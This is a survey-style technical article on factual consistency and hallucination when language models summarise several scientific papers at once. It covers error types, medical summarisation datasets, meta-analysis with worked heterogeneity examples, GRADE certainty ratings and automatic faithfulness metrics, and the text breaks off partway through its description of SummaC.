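# Factual Consistency and Hallucination in Abstractive Multi-Document Summarisation of Scientific Text

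## What it means for a summary of several papers to be faithful

In multi-document summarisation (MDS), a computer program condenses several texts on the same question into one summary that keeps their main information. This would be useful for scientific literature. In medicine, a systematic review, in which a team gathers every study on a question and sums up the results, takes one to two years to complete. *MS2* (DeYoung, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021) found a lag of about eight years between the reviews in its collection and the studies they cite. Researchers have begun to use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for parts of this work, and journals already publish the results (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026, *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*). But the summaries can contain hallucinations, which are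 statements that the source documents contradict or do not support.

The risk of hallucination depends on how the program writes. An extractive summariser copies sentences from the sources, while an abstractive one composes new sentences. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, call the ability to compose a double-edged sword, because it makes the text more readable but can also distort or invent. Copying is safer, but *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) documents summaries made only of copied sentences that still mislead, for instance because a sentence beginning with "but" now follows a different sentence and implies a contrast that the source didn't draw. Copying also suits science badly, because the sentence a reader most wants, about what ten trials show together, may not be in any of the ten papers and would then have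 to be written. Stating what the sources show taken together is called synthesis.

### The task in formal terms

*From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) defines a task in which a model receives *N* documents, *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ, and some conditions, such as a topic or a maximum length. The model must produce one summary that meets all the conditions and is grounded in the documents.

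A summary is faithful, or factually consistent, when its source documents support everything in it. To check this, evaluators usually split the summary into atomic claims, which are minimal statements that a reader can check one at a time. For example, "The drug reduced pain and improved sleep" contains two atomic claims. Evaluators then test whether the source text entails, or implies, each claim. Natural language inference (NLI) models automate this test by predicting whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither.

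A summary sentence can be faithful under one reading and unfaithful under another. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent et al., 2025) gives the example of a news summary that mentions "US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The article supports this phrase if it refers to Trump's comments on climate change and, separately, to Brexit, but not if it means that he commented on both. Two annotators can therefore disagree about a sentence without either having misread the source.

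### True statements that no source contains

Faithfulness concerns the relation between a summary and its sources, while factuality is truth about the world, whether or not the sources contain it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan et al., 2020) illustrates the difference with a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. A fine-tuned GPT model's summary referred to the "2016" election, which is the correct year but does not appear in the article. The same sentence referred to a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin, who does not exist. The journalist's own summary also included the year.

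Maynez and colleagues were inclined to allow such additions because good human summaries draw on background knowledge. Their own data show that this is risky. They had people read the output of four neural summarisers, the best of them built on the early language model BERT, and over 90% of the material added from outside the article was wrong. That rate is for 2020 systems writing one-sentence news summaries, and there is no reason to expect the same rate from a 2026 LLM.

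A better argument for strictness in summaries of evidence does not depend on the error rate. Suppose that ten trials of a drug never measured blood pressure, but a model adds that the drug lowers it, having learned this from other papers in training. Even if the addition is true, readers will think the ten trials showed it and give it the weight of ten trials. A faithful summary also repeats a trial's result even when that result is false.

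### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

An invented set of three trials will serve for the rest of the definitions. All three tested evening light therapy against ordinary lighting.

| Trial | Participants | Sleep per night | Mistakes at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 factory workers | 30 minutes longer with light therapy | not measured |
| B | 900 nurses | no difference | not measured |
| C | 840 drivers | no difference | fewer with light therapy |

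Maynez and colleagues sorted errors by where the material came from. An intrinsic error recombines terms from the source document into something the document does not support, and an extrinsic error brings in material from elsewhere. In a summary of several papers, "Light therapy shortened the factory workers' sleep" is an intrinsic error if it misstates the papers' findings, and "One participant in ten developed headaches" is an extrinsic error if that claim appears in none of them.

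Later authors changed the definition slightly. Huang and colleagues call an error intrinsic if the source contradicts it and extrinsic if the source is neutral about it, which matches the output of an NLI model. The two definitions sometimes disagree. The 2020 paper counts the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" as an intrinsic error because it is built from words in the article. The article neither confirms nor contradicts the phrase, so the newer definition would make the error extrinsic. Anyone comparing counts of the two types across studies has to check which definition the researchers used.

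The word "hallucination" is also used broadly. Belem and colleagues report that up to 75% of the content of LLM summaries was hallucinated, but they counted a bullet point as a hallucination whenever it matched nothing on a list of the points the summary should have contained. Their count therefore included bullets that were off topic or too vague to be useful, many of which would be faithful under the definition used here.

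### What changes when there are several sources

Some recent evidence suggests that the number of sources matters a good deal. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations by passing text between several LLM components. Components that condensed a single document made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sentences sampled, while a component that summarised all the documents returned by a search made them in 62.0%. The comparison is loose because the systems ran on different models, a mistake could be a missing citation as well as an unsupported statement, and the LLM grader matched human labels on only 76% of the 50 sentences checked. Still, the gap is large, and summarising several papers can introduce at least four kinds of error that rarely arise with one.

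**A summary can attach a finding to the wrong study.** "Among nurses, light therapy added 30 minutes of sleep" takes its people from trial B and its result from trial A. Huang and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with two facts, that Jenny likes dancing and Bob likes playing football, from which a model produces "Jenny likes playing football". A set of trial reports contains many facts that can be mixed up this way. A summary can also state a finding correctly but cite the wrong paper. In a manual audit, *ScholarEval* (2025) records Claude 4 Sonnet crediting Gong and colleagues with a paper by Bakalarski and colleagues, and similar misattributions by GPT-4o-search-preview and o4-mini-deep-research. Citation errors should be distinguished from unsupported claims because the two need different fixes. In one of the systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, the component that assembled the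 final report introduced most of the errors in it, but only about 31% of that component's errors were hallucinations. The rest were missing or incomplete citations, or statements based on uncited notes.

A summary can be unfaithful by merging findings from different papers into one that no paper reported. "Drivers who slept longer thanks to light therapy made fewer mistakes" joins the sleep result of trial A to the mistakes result of trial C and suggests a causal link between them. Summarisers already had trouble combining sentences before LLMs. *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) examined sentences that five news summarisers had fused from more than one source sentence, and found that 38.3% introduced incorrect facts. In science, inconsistent terminology can also lead to this error. Al Kalbani and colleagues tested current tools on 102 articles about the "Spanish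 plume", a term that some meteorologists use for a stream of dry air aloft, others for the wider weather pattern around it, and others for both. A summariser that pools statements containing the term may therefore combine claims about different things.

A summary can also be unfaithful by presenting one study's result as shared. "Trials show that light therapy reduces mistakes at work" is wrong because only trial C measured mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) includes the difference between a finding from one laboratory and a finding that others have reproduced among the distinctions any trustworthy synthesis should mark. Belem and colleagues tested something close to this when they told five 2024 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, to report only points that appeared in more than one document. The summaries got shorter, but the hallucination rate rose by about 10%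 on news and 4% on conversations. The instruction evidently affected the models' output, but they had difficulty following it. The documents were news stories and dialogues with no contradictions, so the experiment doesn't show how the same models would have done on trials that disagree.

**Misstating the overall balance.** A summary might read: "In a trial of factory workers, light therapy lengthened sleep by half an hour. In another trial, drivers who used it made fewer mistakes." Both sentences are correct and have sources, and a checker would pass every atomic claim in them. But the summary leaves out that 1,740 of the 1,800 participants were in trials where light therapy made no difference to sleep, so a reader would wrongly conclude that it helps people sleep. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) makes the general point that a supported summary can still omit a qualification needed to preserve the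 source's meaning, and that existing measures of factuality mostly examine the text that is present.

DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, give this last requirement a mathematical form. Each source *j* has a value *z*ⱼ on the property that matters, such as the size of a treatment's effect. The summary as a whole also conveys a value, and that value should match an aggregate of the sources, which they take to be a weighted mean:

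*z* = (1/*N*) × (α₁*z*₁ + α₂*z*₂ + … + αₙ*z*ₙ)

The α's are the weights. For sleep, the three trials have values of 30, 0 and 0 minutes. The two-sentence summary above conveys a value of 30 minutes, but the mean is 10 minutes with equal weights and 1 minute with weights proportional to the number of participants. The participant-weighted mean is closer to what a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling that gives more precise studies more weight) would produce.

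DeYoung and colleagues also use film reviews, and they want a summary of these to reflect the range of opinion as well as the average. Critics who were split over *The Fifth Element* could have the same mean score as critics who all found it middling, and a summary should make clear which happened.

Several papers can together support a claim that none of them supports alone. For example, "Taken together, the trials show almost no effect on sleep" can be the most useful sentence in a summary of three trials, though no single trial entails it. A checker that compares each claim with one document at a time would mark it as a hallucination. In a faithful summary, the papers jointly support every claim, and the summary as a whole represents them fairly. A test that only checks whether each claim is supported can miss an unfair overall picture.

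### The main datasets

Much of the research on scientific MDS uses three collections. Each pairs sets of source documents with human-written reference summaries, which are used as targets in training or for comparison in testing.

| Dataset | Input | Target | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-XScience | the abstract of a paper and the abstracts of papers it cites | one paragraph of the paper's related-work section | 40,528 pairs, with 4.4 cited papers each on average |
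| Cochrane | titles and abstracts of the trials in a systematic review | the "Authors' conclusions" in the review's abstract | 4,528 reviews at first, about 4,600 in a later version; 10 trials each on average |
| MS^2 | background sentences from a review's abstract and the abstracts of its studies | the sentences in the review's abstract that state the overall findings | about 20,000 reviews and 470,000 studies; median of 17 studies per review |

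*Multi-XScience* (Lu, Dong and Charlin, 2020) presents a dataset built from preprints across many fields, with related-work paragraphs as the target summaries. These paragraphs tell readers what earlier authors did and how the new paper fits in. The paper's sample paragraph, on word-sense disambiguation, goes through the cited methods one by one. A model can get such a paragraph wrong by crediting a method to the wrong paper, but there is usually no balance of evidence to misstate.

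The two medical collections do demand synthesis. In *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*, Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2020) assembled the first from the reviews of Cochrane, an international non-profit that reviews evidence on health care. (RCTs are randomised controlled trials.) The target summaries average 75 words, and each input trial abstract averages about 245. In one example, the human reviewers concluded that inhaled antibiotics for cystic fibrosis "probably improves lung function" and reduces flare-ups, that the results could not be pooled into one estimate, and that the best evidence was for one drug, tobramycin. A model based on BART, a text-generating network of the period, wrote that inhaled antibiotics "are effective" against a particular lung infection in these patients and that more trials were needed. The general direction is the same, but the model left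 out "probably", tobramycin and the actual outcomes.

Medical researchers divide a clinical question into four parts: population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova et al., 2023) gives women with gestational diabetes as an example of a population, metformin as an intervention and blood pressure as an outcome. Abstracts seldom state the comparison, so datasets often omit it and use PIO. These categories make errors easier to name. For example, the false sentence about nurses above has the right intervention and outcome but the wrong population.

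Another part is the effect direction, meaning whether the evidence indicates benefit, harm or no detectable effect. Wang, DeYoung and Wallace ran a public competition on both medical datasets, described in *Overview of MSLR2022* (2022). As part of the task, a good summary should agree with the reference on effect direction.

MS^2 is the larger and rougher collection. A classifier chose its target sentences, and when people checked the 4,519 in the test set, they corrected 1,109. Nobody did the same for the training targets. DeYoung and colleagues also had a model label the effect direction for each combination of intervention and outcome, in the reviews and in the studies behind them. Only 53.8% of the study labels matched the review's label, which they took as a sign of how common contradictory evidence is. Some of the mismatch surely reflects disagreement among studies, but some must come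 from the labelling, because the model assigned a direction even to pairs that nobody had studied. In a review of vitamin B12 tablets for older people, the authors wrote that the effect in patients with severe neurological symptoms had "not yet been adequately documented", but the model labelled that sentence "no change".

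## Why scientific studies disagree, and what a correct summary would say

Two trials of the same drug can reach different results by chance, because they tested different doses or patients, or because one team ran its trial badly. A later paper may correct an earlier one, and journals sometimes retract papers. Some disagreements are only apparent, because two papers use the same term in different senses. Agreement can also be only apparent, as when five papers report the same result from the same group of patients. A correct summary would describe each of these situations differently.

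Medical researchers have written detailed rules for most of them. The Cochrane Handbook is the manual for writing Cochrane reviews, and GRADE is a scheme for rating how certain a body of evidence is. More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, have adopted GRADE, according to *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024).

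### Chance and small samples

Suppose three trials compare a drug with a placebo and count heart attacks. Each reports a risk ratio, the risk in the drug group divided by the risk in the placebo group. A risk ratio of 0.80 means the risk was 20% lower with the drug, and 1 means it was the same in both groups. Each estimate also has a standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to have moved it. The standard errors below are for the logarithm of the risk ratio, because statisticians combine ratios on a logarithmic scale.

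| Trial | Risk ratio | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.58 to 1.09 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.56 to 1.09 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.67 to 0.95 | 0.01 |

The confidence interval is the range of effects compatible with the trial's data. By convention, a result is statistically significant when its P value is below 0.05, which here means that the interval excludes 1. Only trial 3 has a statistically significant result.

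The three estimates are almost identical, but someone who counts the trials' conclusions will find two of "no effect" and one of a benefit, and decide that the drug probably doesn't work. This is called vote counting. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, call vote counting by statistical significance "unacceptable", because it treats a trial too small to rule out an important benefit as if it had shown no benefit.

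Adding trials can make the tally less reliable. If the true risk ratio is 0.80, a trial as small as trial 1 has about a 29% chance of reaching significance. Out of 100 such trials, only about 29 would be significant, so a majority count would almost certainly miss the effect. McKenzie and Brennan cite a general proof that, as the number of studies grows, this method's power to detect a real effect tends to zero unless the studies are large and the effect is at least moderate.

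A meta-analysis combines the estimates themselves. In the common inverse-variance method, which Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, set out in the Handbook, each estimate *Y*ᵢ gets a weight of one divided by its squared standard error:

pooled estimate = Σ(*Y*ᵢ / SEᵢ²) / Σ(1 / SEᵢ²)

For the three trials, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Take the natural logarithm of each risk ratio: −0.2231, −0.2485 and −0.2231.
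2. Calculate the weights, 1/SE²: 39.06, 34.60 and 123.46. They add up to 197.12, so trial 3 has 62.6% of the total.
3. Take the weighted average: (39.06 × −0.2231 + 34.60 × −0.2485 + 123.46 × −0.2231) / 197.12 = −0.2276.
4. Find its standard error, 1/√197.12 = 0.0712, and its 95% interval, −0.2276 ± 1.96 × 0.0712, which runs from −0.367 to −0.088.
5. Convert back from logarithms. The pooled risk ratio is 0.80, with an interval of 0.69 to 0.92.

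The evidence therefore shows a clear benefit, and a correct summary would say that the drug reduced the risk of heart attack by about a fifth. In DeYoung and colleagues' synthesis formula, the α values for these trials would be 0.59, 0.53 and 1.88.

An acceptable form of vote counting ignores significance and counts only the direction of each effect. All three trials favour the drug, so the count is three to none. But the count doesn't measure the size of the benefit, and three trials would all point the same way a quarter of the time even if the drug did nothing. McKenzie and Brennan advise using this method only when the papers don't report enough data for a better one. They also warn that authors often count votes without realising it, in phrases such as "most studies found" or "3 of 10 studies showed improvement". Such phrases are easy to write in a short summary of many abstracts, and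 a checker that compares each claim with the sources would accept them.

### "No significant difference" is not "no effect"

The tally is wrong because it counts a non-significant result as a negative one. Trial 1 is compatible with anything from a 42% reduction in risk to a 9% increase, so we can conclude little from it alone. To show that the drug has no important effect, a trial would need a narrow interval around 1, such as 0.97 to 1.03. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, considered misreading non-significant results a far greater problem than the opposite mistake of treating a significant but tiny effect as important.

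Trial authors often write "there was no difference" in their abstracts when they mean that the difference was not statistically significant. A summary that repeats the phrase is faithful to the abstract but also repeats its mistake. A careful summary would give the estimate and its confidence interval, or say that the trial was too small to tell.

Published reviews are imperfect models for a correct summary. *Beyond statistical significance* examined 2,337 Cochrane reviews and found only 139 cases in which a review drew attention to a meaningful difference in a non-significant result. In about a quarter of those cases, the review claimed a benefit or harm without mentioning the statistical uncertainty. Cochrane reviews supply the reference summaries for one of the main datasets, so a system trained on them may also overlook meaningful differences or leave out the uncertainty.

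### When results differ by more than chance

If the three standard errors stay the same but the risk ratios change to 0.50, 1.30 and 0.80, the formula above still gives a pooled risk ratio of 0.79, with an interval of 0.69 to 0.91, almost the same answer as before. Yet the evidence is very different, because the drug now halves the risk of heart attack in trial 1 and appears to raise it in trial 2.

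Statisticians call variation beyond what chance would produce heterogeneity. To detect it, they take each trial's squared distance from the pooled estimate, multiply it by the trial's weight and add up the results. The total is called *Q*, and if chance alone were at work it would on average equal the number of trials minus one, which is 2 here. The statistic *I*² then estimates the share of the variation that chance doesn't account for:

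*I*² = (*Q* − 2) / *Q*, or zero if that is negative

For the original trials, *Q* is 0.02, so *I*² is 0%. For the altered ones, *Q* is 16.8 and *I*² is 88%. Deeks and colleagues call an *I*² of 75% or more considerable heterogeneity, though they warn against fixed thresholds, particularly with few studies.

The calculation above is a fixed-effect analysis, which normally assumes that every trial estimates the same true effect. A random-effects analysis assumes that the true effects differ and estimates their average. It first estimates their variance, called τ², and adds it to each trial's squared standard error before calculating the weights. For the altered trials, τ² is 0.139 when estimated by a standard method. This is much larger than any of the squared standard errors, so the weights become nearly equal, at 32%, 32% and 36%. The pooled risk ratio is 0.80, with an interval of 0.51 to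 1.26. The ratio has hardly changed, but it is no longer clear that the drug helps on average. For the original trials, τ² is zero, so the random-effects and fixed-effect results are the same.

Even the wider interval describes only the uncertainty about the average effect. With enough trials, it can become very narrow while the trials' effects still differ widely. When there are about five or more studies, Deeks and colleagues therefore recommend also giving a prediction interval, which is the range where the effect in a new, similar study is likely to fall. The three altered trials are too few for this, and their prediction interval of 0.12 to 5.30 is so wide that it rules out very little.

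When studies point in opposite directions, Deeks and colleagues say that quoting any average may be misleading, and a fixed-effect average may describe an effect that exists in no actual population. So a summary of the altered trials should not say that the drug reduces heart attacks by a fifth. It also should not say that the drug has no effect, because the effect in trial 1 was large. Coarse labels can easily obscure the difference between conflicting results and null ones. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI systems that conduct meta-analyses, labels the conclusions of published reviews as positive, negative or mixed, and uses "mixed" for both conflicting and null results.

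Whether studies conflict can also depend on the claim being tested. Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 3*, discuss 13 trials of a local painkiller after knee replacement, with an *I*² of about 95%. In 12 of the 13, patients given the painkiller had less pain. But only eight trials showed a reduction of at least 10 points on a 100-point scale, which the reviewers took as the smallest important difference. The trials therefore mostly agree that the painkiller reduces pain, but disagree on whether it does so by an amount that matters to patients. A summariser needs a specific claim to test before it can decide whether to mention disagreement.

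### Different patients, doses, comparisons and outcomes

When heterogeneity has a known cause, the best summary makes two statements instead of one. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of surgery to clear a narrowed artery in the neck. When the right surgeons perform it, it benefits patients who have symptoms and whose artery is 70% to 99% narrowed. It appears to harm patients without symptoms whose artery is less than 30% narrowed. Schünemann and colleagues suggest reviewers consider a separate table of findings for each group.

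Such explanations are easy to find because any two trials differ in many ways, and some difference will always line up with the results. Guyatt and colleagues say that relative effects are usually similar across groups of patients, and put the burden of proof on anyone who claims otherwise. They find a claimed difference more credible if it was one of a few hypotheses, if its direction was predicted before the analysis, and if the comparison was made within trials rather than between them. One review of beta blockers for heart failure found 18% fewer deaths for every additional five beats per minute that the drugs slowed the heart. The reviewers had planned the analysis and chance was an unlikely explanation (P = 0.006), but they had tested 12 hypotheses and made comparisons only between trials. Guyatt and colleagues rated the finding moderately credible, so a summary could reasonably include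 it with some hedging.

Statistical significance can also mislead a summariser about differences between subgroups. If trials 1 and 2 in the original example had enrolled women and trial 3 men, a summariser might write that the drug works in men but not in women. The estimates are practically the same, so the claim would have no basis. Cochrane's conduct standards require a formal test of the difference between groups, because comparing the groups' levels of significance "can be very misleading".

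Results that agree can appear to conflict because of the choice of outcome measure. In an illustration by Guyatt and colleagues, a treatment cuts the risk of a bad outcome by a third in every group. Among high-risk patients that is 10 fewer bad outcomes per 100 people, and among low-risk patients it is 1 fewer. If one paper reports the first figure and another the second, they will seem to disagree by a factor of ten. A good summary would give the shared relative effect and the absolute reduction for each group.

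### Bias and the certainty of the evidence

A meta-analysis weights trials by their precision, so a large but badly run trial can dominate the result. Deeks and colleagues add that a random-effects analysis can make bias worse, because it gives relatively more weight to small trials, which sometimes exaggerate benefits. An earlier edition of Cochrane's Handbook points out that studies can agree with one another and still all be flawed, in which case the conclusions should be weaker than if the studies had been rigorous.

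GRADE deals with this by rating the certainty of the evidence separately from the size of the effect. The rating applies to one outcome at a time and has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. As Schünemann and colleagues describe it, evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then usually lower the rating by one level, or two if the problem is severe, for each of the following:

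- risk of bias, for example because patients knew which treatment they were getting
- inconsistency, meaning differences between results that nobody can explain
- indirectness, when the trials studied somewhat different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the question
- imprecision, when the confidence interval is too wide
- publication bias, when studies with unwelcome results have probably gone unpublished

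Fourteen trials of flavonoids (a group of plant compounds) for treating haemorrhoids illustrate the last problem. The trials appeared to show large benefits, but they included only 1,432 patients in total, and Schünemann and colleagues note that companies were heavily involved in most of them. A summary that said only "Fourteen trials found large benefits" would report the papers accurately but give readers far too much confidence.

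The rating affects how the summary should be worded. In a sample table on probiotics for children taking antibiotics, the treatment "probably decreases" diarrhoea in children under five (moderate certainty) and "may decrease" it in older children (low certainty). When Wallace and colleagues' model dropped the word "probably" from the conclusion about inhaled antibiotics, it made the evidence sound stronger than the reviewers thought. In the drug example, "reduces heart attacks by about a fifth" would be right if the three original trials were well run. If most of the evidence came from trials with a serious flaw, the summary should say "probably reduces", even though the pooled figure would still be 0.80.

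DeYoung and colleagues reproduce a Cochrane review that covers two small trials of ibuprofen for children with migraine. One trial reported that the drug was "effective and well-tolerated", particularly in boys. The reviewers wrote that "low quality evidence" suggested ibuprofen "appears to improve pain freedom", and their conclusion didn't mention boys. A model that copied the trial's confident wording would be faithful to one abstract but not to the evidence as a whole.

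### Later, retracted and overlapping papers

A newer trial should be pooled with older ones rather than replace them, unless it corrects a specific error, and a small trial from 2026 should still count for less than a large one from 2010. Deeks and colleagues advise against excluding a study because its result is out of line with the others, since that can introduce bias. But if a journal retracts a paper for unreliable data, the summary should leave the result out, because the reason for excluding it doesn't depend on the direction of the result. The summary should also mention the retraction if readers are likely to have seen the original claim. A summariser can do this only if it has the paper's current status as well as its text, because the abstract may not change after a retraction.

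A single study can also produce several papers. Xie and colleagues distinguish between a study, which is an investigation, and an article, which describes its methods or results. One trial may lead to a main article, a long-term follow-up and an analysis of side effects. McKenzie and Brennan say that only one result per study should enter a synthesis of a given outcome. Suppose that trial 3 in the original example is reported in two articles, which a summariser treats as separate trials. The pooled risk ratio stays at 0.80, but the interval narrows from 0.69–0.92 to 0.72–0.89, even though no extra patients were studied. A correct summary would cite both articles but count them as one trial.

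Inconsistent terms can cause similar confusion. Meteorologists who use "Spanish plume" for different parts of the weather may seem to contradict one another when they don't. In medicine, "risk" can cause the same confusion. If a treatment lowers a risk from 80% to 60%, the risk ratio is 0.75. But the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, fall from 4 to 1.5, so the odds ratio is 0.375. Deeks and colleagues say there are many published examples of authors misreading odds ratios as risk ratios. So two papers could report identical data and appear to differ twofold. A correct summary would state both results in the same terms, which removes the apparent conflict.

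### Why keeping what the sources share doesn't work

A sensible rule for summarising news is to keep what the sources have in common. When ten outlets cover the same earthquake, the facts most of them repeat are usually the important ones, and a claim found in only one report is more likely to be a detail or a mistake. Trials differ from these reports because each one measures the effect separately, with different patients and a different amount of error.

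A model that perfectly followed the instruction Belem and colleagues gave theirs, to report only points found in more than one document, could still produce a bad summary of trials. For the original three trials, this rule selects the wrong finding, because two of the abstracts would probably say that the drug made no significant difference to heart attacks, and none would give the pooled result. The altered trials share no result, so the rule might leave only the fact that all three tested the drug. It would also tend to drop details found in a single paper, such as an unusual dose, which may explain the disagreement. And it would favour claims repeated in duplicate articles, since a claim from one dataset looks well supported when five papers repeat it.

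### Hiding, reporting, explaining or resolving a conflict

A summary can treat conflicting results in four ways. It can hide the conflict by citing studies from only one side or by giving an average as if the studies agreed. It can also report that the studies differ, explain why they differ, or say which conclusion the evidence supports.

For the altered trials, the summary "The drug reduces heart attacks by about a fifth" omits the conflict between the results. A summary that includes it might read: "One trial found that the drug halved the risk of heart attack, and another found a smaller reduction. In a third trial, the risk was higher with the drug, though this could be chance." This version is less satisfying to read, but the evidence supports nothing stronger if nobody knows why the results differ.

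An explanation of why studies disagree needs its own evidence. The account of neck surgery above has it, because reviewers found different effects in identifiable groups of patients. But if a model writes that trial 1 had a different result because it used a higher dose, that causal claim is a hallucination unless a source supports it, even if the model states every dose correctly. Human reviewers face the same restriction. Deeks and colleagues say that explanations devised after seeing the results can at best suggest hypotheses, and generally don't belong in a review's conclusions. A summary could still mention the doses and say that no one has tested whether they matter.

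Reporting each study's finding separately can also mislead. "Two trials found no significant effect, but a third found a benefit" may describe each trial accurately, but it implies a conflict even when the three estimates agree. In that case, the summary should say, "All three trials estimate a reduction of about a fifth, but two were too small for the result to be statistically significant." Writing this requires the estimates and their standard errors, or enough information to calculate them, and an abstract that reports only "no significant difference" provides neither.

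## How automatic measures check a summary against many sources

The usual automatic measures compare a summary with a reference summary or look in the sources for support for each statement. None of them works out the correct answer from the three original heart-attack trials, that the drug cuts the risk by about a fifth, and checks the summary against it. Researchers designed most of these measures for single documents, so applying them to several papers requires a rule for combining the evidence. The common rules work badly when the papers disagree.

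### Matching words against a reference summary

ROUGE, for many years the standard measure, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. An *n*-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and ROUGE-*n* combines two fractions:

precision = shared *n*-grams / *n*-grams in the summary

recall = shared *n*-grams / *n*-grams in the reference

ROUGE-*n* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

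A variant called ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.

ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with a reference summary, so it can score a false summary above a correct one. If the reference is "The drug reduced the risk of heart attack", the false summary "The drug did not reduce the risk of heart attack" shares seven of its ten words with the reference and scores 0.78. The correct summary "Fewer treated patients had a heart attack" shares only two words and scores 0.27. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) gives a similar example, "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" and its negation, which share nearly all their words.

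BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the word in its context. For every word in the summary, the program finds the most similar word in the reference, and the average of these similarities is the precision. Recall is the same kind of average, calculated by matching each word in the reference to the most similar word in the summary. "Fewer" can now partly match "reduced", so the correct summary should score higher than it did under ROUGE. But a negation may lower the score very little, because "not" is still one word among ten.

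Some measures represent each summary as a single vector and compare the vectors. Wang and colleagues tried three of these on medical reviews and named one "NLI" because its underlying model was trained on natural language inference (NLI) data. The name is misleading because the measure only calculates how close two vectors are and doesn't test whether one text implies the other.

None of these measures uses the source documents. Disagreement among the trials affects the score only through what the reference's author wrote about it. An invented finding also lowers a summary's score no more than a true finding of the same length that the author omitted.

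### Matching treatments and effect directions

Other reference-based measures check for medical content. For PIO-Overlap, Wang and colleagues used a model to extract the populations, interventions and outcomes from both summaries, then calculated the share of those in the reference that also occur in the generated summary. This can detect a summary about the wrong patients or drug, but the false summary above would get a perfect score because it has the right drug and outcome.

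*MS²* (DeYoung, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021) compared effect directions using a measure called Delta-EI, which is calculated in four steps. "EI" stands for evidence inference, the task of working out from a text how a treatment affected an outcome.

1. A model marks the interventions and outcomes in the review, and the program pairs every intervention with every outcome.
2. For each pair, another model finds the most relevant sentence in the reference summary. It then estimates the probabilities that the intervention increases the outcome, decreases it or leaves it unchanged. These three probabilities form a distribution, *P*.
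3. The same model does this for the generated summary, which gives a distribution *Q*.
4. The program calculates the Jensen-Shannon distance between *P* and *Q*, and averages it over all the pairs.

The distance compares each distribution with their midpoint, *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

distance = √[½ Σ *P* ln(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* ln(*Q*/*M*)]

The distance between the two distributions is 0 when they are identical and √(ln 2), about 0.83, when they do not overlap. Lower Delta-EI scores are better, and the score is 0.42 if the model is certain about every pair and the two summaries agree on half of them.

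The score also depends on how confident the model is. For example, if the model gives the reference a 70% probability of "decreases" and 30% of "no change", and gives the generated summary 30% and 70%, the distance is only 0.29 even though the most likely directions differ.

An earlier version by Wallace and colleagues had only two categories, "significant difference" and "no significant difference", so a summary that reported harm where the reference reported benefit could get a perfect score. Delta-EI separates increases from decreases, but it still has no category for conflicting or insufficient evidence. This is a serious gap, because annotators judged that 39 of 133 reference summaries from MS^2 reported insufficient evidence. Mistakes also accumulate from one step to the next, and the pairing step creates combinations that no trial studied. Wang and colleagues call the measure noisy,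 though they see some promise in it.

Delta-EI suits synthesis better than ROUGE because it compares the summary's overall finding with a reference finding. But the reference has to come from a human-written review, which doesn't exist for a new question.

### Testing whether the sources entail each sentence

Measures based on entailment do not use a reference summary. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier called FactCC to compare each summary sentence with the whole source document and label it consistent or inconsistent. They had no large set of labelled summaries, so they made training examples by rule from sentences in news articles. They made consistent examples by translating sentences into another language and back, and inconsistent ones by adding or removing "not" or by swapping a name,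 number or pronoun for another.

Some of these artificial errors resemble errors in summaries of trials, such as a number taken from the wrong place. But every consistent example restates a single sentence, so the training data includes no correct statements about several studies together. Input length is also a problem, because FactCC uses BERT, which accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the median review in MS^2 has about 6,700 tokens of study abstracts.

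Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SUMMAC*, showed how an NLI model can fail when it receives a whole document at once. In their example, a model gave a 91% probability that a news article entailed a three-sentence summary, although the third sentence had no support. NLI models mostly learn from pairs of single sentences, so Laban and colleagues split both texts into sentences and tested every pair. The probabilities of entailment for that example were:

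| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The simpler version of their measure, SummaC, takes the highest value in each column and averages these values over the summary's sentences:

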